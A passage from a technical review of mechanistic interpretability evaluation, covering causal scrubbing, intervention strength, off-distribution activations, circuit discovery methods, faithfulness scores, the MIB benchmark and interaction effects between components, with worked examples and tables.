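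Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a shortlist of components to examine needs a good ranking, which the forecasts in the table's first row provide perfectly. Someone choosing a steering strength needs forecasts of the right size. A single correction factor can sometimes fix the size, as dividing the first row's forecasts by ten makes them exact, but the factor has to come from interventions outside the test. Even with the best possible factor, the normalised squared error cannot fall below 1 − cosine², so a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of at least 0.19. Shah and colleagues scored their linear rule by Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by a common scale factor or a constant offset, so their results are stronger evidence for the rule's relative forecasts than for its absolute ones.

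Forecasts of whether an effect will be positive or negative need their own baseline. If both directions are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time, but if 70% of effects are positive, always forecasting "up" is right 70% of the time. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered runs to predict whether major side effects would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68–78% of the cases their method flagged. They report beating simple baselines by a substantial margin. The restriction to flagged cases also matters, because a forecaster who makes predictions only when confident should be right more often.

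### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far score forecasts one intervention at a time. Causal scrubbing instead tests a whole hypothesis about how a network produces a behaviour. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the method in its post *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the algorithm the network supposedly carries out, and a rule matching the parts of one diagram to the parts of the other.

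Any such hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and we think component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. We also think the third number and component C are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), we can then give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements together, choosing the substitute inputs at random. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

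Redwood Research chose resampling over zero ablation because resampling removes only the information a component carries about the particular input. The score is the percentage of performance recovered, where 100% corresponds to the original network's loss (its average prediction error) and 0% to the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers.

Researchers tested three claims about the attention heads of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Two pairs of these claims recovered 88% and 84%. All three together recovered 72%, since a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. A second study looked at induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The standard account of how they work recovered 35%. When the researchers allowed for other routes by which information could reach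 these heads, including comparisons of three consecutive tokens, the score rose to 86%.

A hypothesis can get a high score in causal scrubbing without correctly predicting what happens when the relevant variable of the algorithm changes. Geiger and colleagues describe the replacements as interchange interventions in which the two inputs agree on that variable, so every forecast tested is a forecast of no change. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) recounts an example by Scheurer and colleagues in which two hypotheses with different internal steps but the same outputs both get perfect scores. For such reasons, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction.

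Errors can also cancel out. Some components suppress a behaviour, as the Negative Name Movers do in indirect object identification. A hypothesis that omits them overstates performance, which can hide the fact that it also omits components that help. The method is also limited by the computation it requires. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for fairly complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially and each path needs part of a run.

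Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the method, later wrote that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. He also said that the disappointing scores had led the team to give up interpretability research. In another comment, the team regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the percentages. A reader replied that hypotheses about small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the test.

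### Interventions of unequal strength

One intervention may have twice the effect of another because it changes a more important direction in the network, or only because it is stronger. A fair comparison has to hold strength constant, but there is more than one way to measure strength.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show how much the choice can matter. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The list of coefficients is called a code, and different fitting methods can give different codes for the same activation. The team used codes to build patches that move one sentence's activations towards another's, for instance to shift a model's prediction from "is" to "are". They compared patches built from refitted codes against a reference,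 patches built from the autoencoder's own codes.

On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, they first rescaled each alternative patch to the same total length as its reference. The two patches' effects then differed by 0.181 logits on average, and the alternative failed to change the model's preference on 11 of the 175 inputs where the reference had changed it. Next, they rescaled each patch until it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount as the reference. The average difference fell to 0.021 logits, and the alternative reproduced every change of preference. Most of the original gap therefore came from how equal strength was defined, though someone who had matched only the lengths might have concluded that the refitted codes encoded grammar slightly differently.

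Matching on outputs isn't always best. In a test of "himself" against "herself" on 24 inputs, matching the length separately at each token gave a gap of 0.012, while matching on outputs gave 0.047 and matching total length gave 0.085. Matching on outputs also requires running the intervention under study, so Zhang and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic. A forecaster has to define strength by something known in advance, such as length at each token, and should check whether the conclusions hold under a second definition.

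### States the network never reaches

Some interventions put a network into states that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with activations that always lie within a circle of radius r. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce such states unless the region of natural activations is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce activations that differ measurably from natural ones.

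Their main example is a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if its units' activations sum to more than zero. Class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four, so a partial model without it fits the undisturbed network exactly.

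To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B input, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, but the third becomes 0.5 and the answer changes to A, whereas the partial model would have forecast no change. The intervention worked through a unit that the network never uses on natural inputs, even though the result seems to confirm that the researcher has found what distinguishes the classes.

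Other departures are harmless, such as changes along directions that later layers ignore. An intervention that looks harmless on the test prompts can still alter the output on others, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far activations depart from their natural range and repeating the intervention in several contexts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates part of this. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. This threshold can flag natural activations too, because with d independent, normally distributed coordinates a typical one lies at a distance of about √d. Setting the threshold from undisturbed runs would be safer.

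Researchers disagree about how much these hidden pathways undermine earlier findings. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching part of an activation can create an "interpretability illusion" by switching on a dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their methods.

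An effect that runs through a dormant pathway is misleading evidence about how the network normally works. It is still a real effect of the intervention, so a partial model meant to predict what the intervention will do needs to include the pathway. Shah and colleagues take this second view of ablation, and set out to predict the result of pushing activations away from their usual values.

### Forecasts on new inputs

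A partial model that passes its tests on familiar inputs may still fail on new ones. The best-known demonstration is by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023; conference version 2024). They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the queries and keys of the second attention layer and compared the simplified networks with the originals.

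A simplified network with only four dimensions left in the queries and keys made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original. A different simplification made the layer attend only to its single best match. This version matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but would have led to a slight overestimate on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, about 75% of which the original got right.

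Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in a function, left 75% of predictions about repeated words unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in unfamiliar programming languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help the model predict brackets. They suggest that simplification keeps the most prominent features, which are enough for easy cases, but loses weaker ones that matter for hard cases. They tested only small models and simplified one component at a time.

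Later work has found the same weakness in feature dictionaries. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a change in the inputs, such as a switch to another language, can make a network use directions that a dictionary trained on the original inputs does not capture.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket sequences. The training data fitted two rules equally well: the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or the brackets nest properly. Only new sequences such as "))((" could reveal which rule a model had learned. In some models, attention heads tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones in familiar sequences. Those models usually applied the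 nesting rule to new sequences. So internal patterns on familiar inputs can forecast behaviour on new ones, at least when researchers have many similar models to learn from and only a few possible rules to choose between.

The same approach would have forecast the effects of interventions poorly. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights, accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on new sequences changed substantially, dropping in models with one type of bracket-tracking head and rising in models with another. Across models, the ablation's effects on familiar and new sequences correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar sequences but become unreliable on new ones.

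## Circuits that keep a few components and switch off the rest

A circuit implies that the network will behave about the same on the task if everything outside the circuit is switched off, which researchers can test directly. Most of the evidence about automatically discovered circuits comes from testing this one prediction. The test is demanding, because a circuit may contain only a few percent of the network's connections, but it covers a narrow range of interventions.

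### How researchers find a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by tracing paths backwards from the output. Automated methods start from a graph of the network in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by this count. Cutting an edge means giving the later node a replacement for the earlier node's output, while every other node still receives the real output.

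The most direct method cuts one edge at a time. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, define an edge's score as the average change in performance when the edge's value is replaced with the one it would have on an altered prompt. For an IOI prompt, the alteration might replace the repeated name with a new one. This method takes at least one run of the network per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 200 prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used it only on GPT-2 small because the larger models they studied have about a million edges each.

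Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the edge's value. Suppose the output is max(0, e − 4), where e is the edge's value, and patching changes e from 6 to 0. The output falls by 2, but the gradient at e = 6 is 1, so EAP predicts a fall of 6.

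A refinement called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the slope at several points between the altered prompt and the original. In the example, the slope is 0 when e is below 4 and 1 when e is above 4, so the average along the path is 1/3 and the forecast is a fall of 2, which is exactly right. In a real network the forecast is approximate, because moving the input along the path changes all the edges at once.

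Once the edges have scores, the simplest rule keeps a chosen number of the highest-scoring ones. Another rule builds the circuit backwards from the output, adding an edge only if it leads into a part already chosen. ACDC instead removes edges one at a time. Edge pruning gives each edge an adjustable setting between "keep" and "cut". It trains these settings by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping edges, while the network's weights stay frozen. Edge pruning evaluates edges in combination, whereas EAP scores each one separately and so misses effects that depend on several edges.

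### The faithfulness score

The usual score compares the circuit with the full network and with an "empty" circuit, in which every edge carries its value from the altered prompt:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of performance, usually the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose m is 3.5 for the full network and −0.5 for the empty circuit, a gap of 4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.7 scores (2.7 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.8. A circuit with a difference of 4.3 scores 1.2, perhaps because it leaves out components that suppress the right answer. A circuit with a difference of −0.9 scores −0.1, which is worse than the empty circuit's score of 0.

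Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are common. Rai and colleagues got them in 125 of 817 measurements, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. The most misleading ones arise when the denominator is small. In Wu and Barez's example, a multiple-choice question about marketing, m is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. It was −0.04 for the full network, −0.16 for the empty circuit and 0.10 for the circuit under test. That circuit's faithfulness was therefore about 2.2, although its m was further from the full network's than the empty circuit's was. Wu and Barez propose a bounded score that divides the circuit's distance from the full network by the empty circuit's distance from the full network, then subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of 0. This circuit scores 0 by that formula.

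### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit discovery methods on shared models and tasks. It takes nine circuits from each method, containing between 0.1% and 50% of the network, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

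If a method's circuits score 0.6 at half the sizes and 1.4 at the other half, its CPR is 1.0 and its CMD is 0.4. A method that scores 1 at every size has the same CPR but a CMD of 0. A method that scores 1.4 at every size has a CPR of 1.4 and a CMD of 0.4. Only CMD suits a partial model meant to predict what the network does, because a circuit that outperforms the network predicts its behavior incorrectly. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) consider CPR useful for finding components that help a model do a task well.

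Their shared task, a contest on MIB, drew eight circuit methods from three teams. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, one team, Nikankin and colleagues (2025), looked for edges whose scores kept the same sign when they resampled the training prompts, and used integer programming to assemble the circuit. They chose edges differently for CPR and CMD, because including edges that hurt performance lowers CPR but can improve CMD. The table gives CMD on the private test prompts for four of the benchmark's model and task combinations. MCQA is a multiple-choice task whose prompts contain the answer, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

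| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 | MCQA, Llama 3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, edges scored by mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, edges scored by patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' entry | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not entered |

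On IOI the leading methods are almost perfect, so the benchmark barely separates them. They do worse on the science questions, and the entry that did best on IOI in GPT-2 small did badly on MCQA in Llama 3.1, although that test has only 50 prompts. The benchmark tested every method by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from altered prompts. The second and third rows therefore also show how the error changes when researchers find a circuit with one kind of ablation and test it with another. In GPT-2 small it was almost ten times as large.

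The highest CPR scores in the contest came from an ensemble that averaged edge scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning. It scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which means its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full network does.

The leaderboard remains open, and newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares a gradient-based method called RelP with the methods in the original benchmark on five tasks in Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two more methods, JuntaLearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from the public test set. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full network's performance. Its average CMD, calculated from the reported totals,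 was about 0.92, much worse than JuntaLearner's average of about 0.24.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A score helps researchers choose between circuits only if better circuits tend to score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would naturally preserve more of the network's behaviour. They scored each circuit on 100 validation prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's, as measured by KL divergence. Then they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network on 100 other prompts, including when the network was wrong. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better validation score matched the network's answers less often on the other prompts.

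Four of their tasks had published circuits: IOI, completing a date range with a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of an acronym. In the first experiment, they edited the published circuits without using a discovery method, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit for the same number of components from outside it. In the second, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-pruning method called Edge-SP 30 times each per task, and took circuits of the published size from every run.

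Each entry in the table is the percentage of circuit pairs that were misranked. The number in brackets is the average held-out performance lost in those pairs, in percentage points, by choosing the circuit with the higher validation score. The columns show which ablation produced that score.

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1 (2.75) | 24.7 (6.27) | 19.5 (14.99) |
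| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.21) | 6.2 (1.09) | 53.4 (25.52) |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6 (1.46) | 12.7 (3.63) | 18.6 (5.46) |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8 (4.01) | 20.2 (15.70) | 33.8 (25.48) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 (1.82) | 23.1 (2.59) | 44.1 (4.07) |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.10) | 46.2 (1.54) | 37.6 (1.44) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 (0.87) | 25.2 (1.26) | 39.9 (1.40) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 (1.96) | 18.8 (4.25) | 42.9 (11.75) |

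Under resampling, the validation score picked the wrong circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs from discovery methods. The average loss was small, at 0.87 to 1.96 points. Each test prompt drew replacement values from three other prompts, giving 300 answers on a task with one answer per prompt, so this loss amounts to about three to six answers. Some of these reversals may reflect ordinary differences between the two sets of prompts, or between matching probabilities and matching answers. Some losses were clearly substantial among the edited circuits, where 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling had a loss of at least 5 points. Scoring by logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar error rates for the discovered circuits.

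The errors were often larger under zero ablation. On Greater-Than, misranking among the edited circuits rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the average loss rose from 1.21 to 25.52 points. Geng and colleagues also used ten small networks from InterpBench, a collection of networks with known mechanisms. In one of these, an altered circuit had a higher zero-ablation score than the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

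However, the held-out measure uses resampling, which gives the components outside the circuit values from other prompts, so it is not a privileged test of the network's real mechanism. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the network's answers without recovering how the network produces them. The zero-ablation column therefore measures how well a circuit's score under zero ablation predicts its performance under resampling. For the edited Greater-Than circuits, that score predicted no better than chance.

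Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment with a held-out gap of at least half a point, and checked that the wrong order persisted on the test prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact network's signals on some of the excluded edges and scored both circuits again. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges per pair and counted a success only if the same selection put the better circuit ahead on both the validation and the test prompts.

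This reversed 96 of the 100 errors. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough, where each group consists of the edges leading into one component. The circuits did not change, so the surrounding signals must have contributed to the wrong order. But Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may also supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself. Fifty attempts also allow many chances to reverse a close result, so it matters how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. Because the study chose pairs with persistent errors, 96% is not an estimate for misranked pairs in general.

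### Circuits on other forms of a task

A circuit's score also depends on the prompts. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of name. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the new variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

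| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. Whether a circuit transferred could depend on that box's position in the list. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for the last box scored 0.93. Circuits for sequence completion, which asks the model to continue a repeated pattern, transferred every time, so a change of wording or complexity does not always require a new circuit.

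The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred to the other variant are the strongest sign that a model uses different mechanisms for different forms of a task. For each variant, the next table gives the faithfulness of the circuit found on that variant ("own") and of the circuit found on the paired variant ("other").

| Model and task | Variant A | Variant B | On A: own, other | On B: own, other |
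|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Names | Letters | 0.73, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, IOI | Names | Letters | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5, IOI | Names | Letters | 0.93, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1, IOI | Three people | Extra sentence | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1, entity binding | First box | Last box | 0.97, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5, entity binding | Third box | Last box | 1.08, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.39 |
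| Qwen2.5, entity binding | Fourth box | Last box | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.63 |

Replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y" caused a failure in all three models. Many of the transferred circuits still recovered most of the behaviour, so a failure here often means that a circuit did measurably worse, not that it was useless. One failure depends on the choice of score. On questions about the third box, Qwen2.5's own circuit scored 1.08 and the transferred one scored 0.96, which is closer to the full network's score of 1. CMD measures distance from 1, so the transfer succeeded by that measure.

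The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. Rai and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of only 0.58.

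High faithfulness on a whole dataset can also hide a mixture of mechanisms. In Llama 3.1, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on arithmetic. When Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. About 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the combined score would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. The result also depends on the discovery method, since with EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

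Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their patterns of edge scores before looking for circuits. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random, so it helps mainly when the difference between variants is large.

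### Other ablations and other samples

Researchers had already found in 2024 that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how they ablate. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to cut nodes or edges, what replacement value to use, which tokens to intervene at, whether to ablate parts of a normal run or restore parts of an ablated one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the published studies it compares make the same six choices, so faithfulness scores from different studies may not measure the same thing.

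The circuit found also depends on the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, giving an index of 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is at least 0.8.

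Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of cutting an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP added approximation error, and the standard deviation of its scores was often larger than their mean. Averaging over a limited number of prompts leaves some of this noise in the scores, and small differences then change which edges pass the cut-off and end up in the circuit.

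The settings of the discovery method had an even larger effect. For Greater-Than in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one configuration of EAP-IG found a circuit of 10 edges and another found one of 28. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the full network on about 20% of prompts. Someone planning an intervention would therefore target very different components depending on which circuit they used, and the error rates give no reason to trust one over the other. The IOI circuits in this comparison had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the network on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that pass a faithfulness test.

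### What a faithful circuit lets one forecast

If a circuit's faithfulness is close to 1, a researcher can predict the average result of ablating everything outside it, on similar prompts and with the same kind of replacement value. The evidence for this is good on tasks such as IOI. The prediction may not hold for individual prompts, because a circuit can average 1 while scoring above 1 on some and below 1 on others.

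The forecast does not cover ablating only some of the components outside the circuit. Suppose two outside components add 2 and −2 to the logit difference. Ablating both changes nothing, so a circuit without them has a faithfulness of 1. But ablating only the first lowers the logit difference by 2. A researcher who inferred from this score that nothing outside the circuit matters would have forecast no change.

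A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit's components are enough to produce the behaviour. The effect of ablating one of them in the full network also depends on whether backup heads elsewhere take over, so a high score does not establish what that effect will be. One could run the circuit alone without that component and use the result to predict the effect in the full network, but the faithfulness score does not test such predictions.

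The Greater-Than and entity-binding results show that a circuit needs a new test when the replacement value or the form of the prompt changes. Steering and further training differ even more from what the score measures, and training can also change the weights used to compute the edge scores.

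## Why the effects of single components do not add up

The simplest way to predict the effect of a large intervention is to add up the measured effects of smaller ones. This works only if each component's effect is the same regardless of the state of the others. In a transformer, changing one component can change the effect of a later one. The part of a component's effect that depends on the state of other components is called an interaction effect. Interactions are why a faithful circuit can poorly predict the effect of ablating one of its heads. Self-repair is the best-known example of an interaction.

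### Noising and denoising give different answers

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions affect the result even when a researcher patches a single component. Call the normal prompt a and the altered prompt a′. M(a) is the activation of component M on the normal prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the network's output on the normal prompt when M takes its activation from the altered one. Two prompts and two activations for M make four possible runs, and the table gives invented logit differences for each.

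| | M from the normal prompt | M from the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else from the normal prompt | Y(a) = 4 | Y(a, M(a′)) = 3.5 |
| Everything else from the altered prompt | Y(a′, M(a)) = 1 | Y(a′) = 0 |

Noising compares the two runs in the top row. It measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5

Denoising compares the two runs in the bottom row, which gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

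PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 1 − 0 = 1

Both measure the same change in M, but against a different background. The gap between them is the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 4 − 1 − 3.5 + 0 = −0.5

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction is negative here because M adds less when the rest of the network is working normally, as would happen if another component could do the same job. A positive interaction means that M needs the other components to have its effect. Epidemiologists study the same quantity. In one study, drinking alcohol was associated with more infection by the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and less in older people, so no single figure for alcohol's effect would have described both groups.

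Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat PIE as the component's own effect and NIE as that effect plus an interaction. The arithmetic would work equally well with NIE as the component's own effect and PIE as NIE minus the interaction. Which effect to use for forecasting depends on the intervention. The correct forecast is 0.5 for patching M in a working network and 1 for restoring M in a disrupted one. Using either value to predict the effect of the other intervention would give the wrong answer.

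### When interactions are small

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream and the other heads in the layer carry information past it. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how sharply the function curves. It follows that the size of the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature between the four runs.

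For example, suppose the output is z², where z is 0 on the altered prompt, M adds 1 to z and the bypass adds 2. The output is 0 with neither addition, 1 with M's alone, 4 with the bypass's alone and 9 with both, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. This is the product of the two additions, 1 and 2, and the second derivative of z², which is 2. If the output were 3z, the four values would be 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the interaction would be zero.

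Interactions therefore vanish if changing the prompt leaves either M or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects add, as they do when the output is a linear function of the stream. Interactions should also be small when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's attention heads by NIE and by PIE, then correlating the two rankings.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
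|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

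The choice of patching method hardly matters when the correlation is 0.996, but when it is 0.10, one method's list of the most important heads is almost useless for predicting the other's. How similar the prompts are explains much of the pattern in GPT-2 small, but the two larger models had much lower correlations with the same kinds of prompts.

Choosing very similar prompts to avoid interactions can hide components that contribute to the task. After swapping the two names in an IOI prompt, the altered prompt still contains a repeated name, so noising ranks none of the four Induction heads among the top 26. These heads help detect the repetition, and their contribution shows up only when the altered prompt has no repeated name.

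Some artificial test networks also have unusually small interactions. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into a transformer and stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001. A method that adds up single effects could do very well on these networks and still fail on a trained language model.

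### Extra terms for groups

Patching several components at once brings in further interactions between them. For two components A and B,

effect of ablating both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is their cross-interaction. In the backup example with A at 5, the separate ablations lower the output by 1 and 0 and the joint one lowers it by 5, so the cross-interaction is 4. Three components have three pair terms and one term for the whole trio, and n components have 2ⁿ − n − 1 terms in all. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is about 67 million.

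Even the effects of just two components may not add up. In GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit, ablating the second MLP block lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but ablating both blocks lowers the score by 1.107. Each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so single ablations understate their combined effect.

Ablating more components can do less damage. On 1,000 IOI prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads reduced the average logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the network reduced it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the prompts, so a few unusual cases cannot explain the difference in averages.

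The effects do not add up because the other 118 heads act in the opposite direction once the circuit is removed. Ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact. Without the circuit, they push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two effects, −2.52. Adding the groups' separate effects would have predicted that ablating both lowers the logit difference by 6.19.

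### What interactions look like in the IOI circuit

The same experiment produced separate figures for every head. The table shows six of them, in logits.

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
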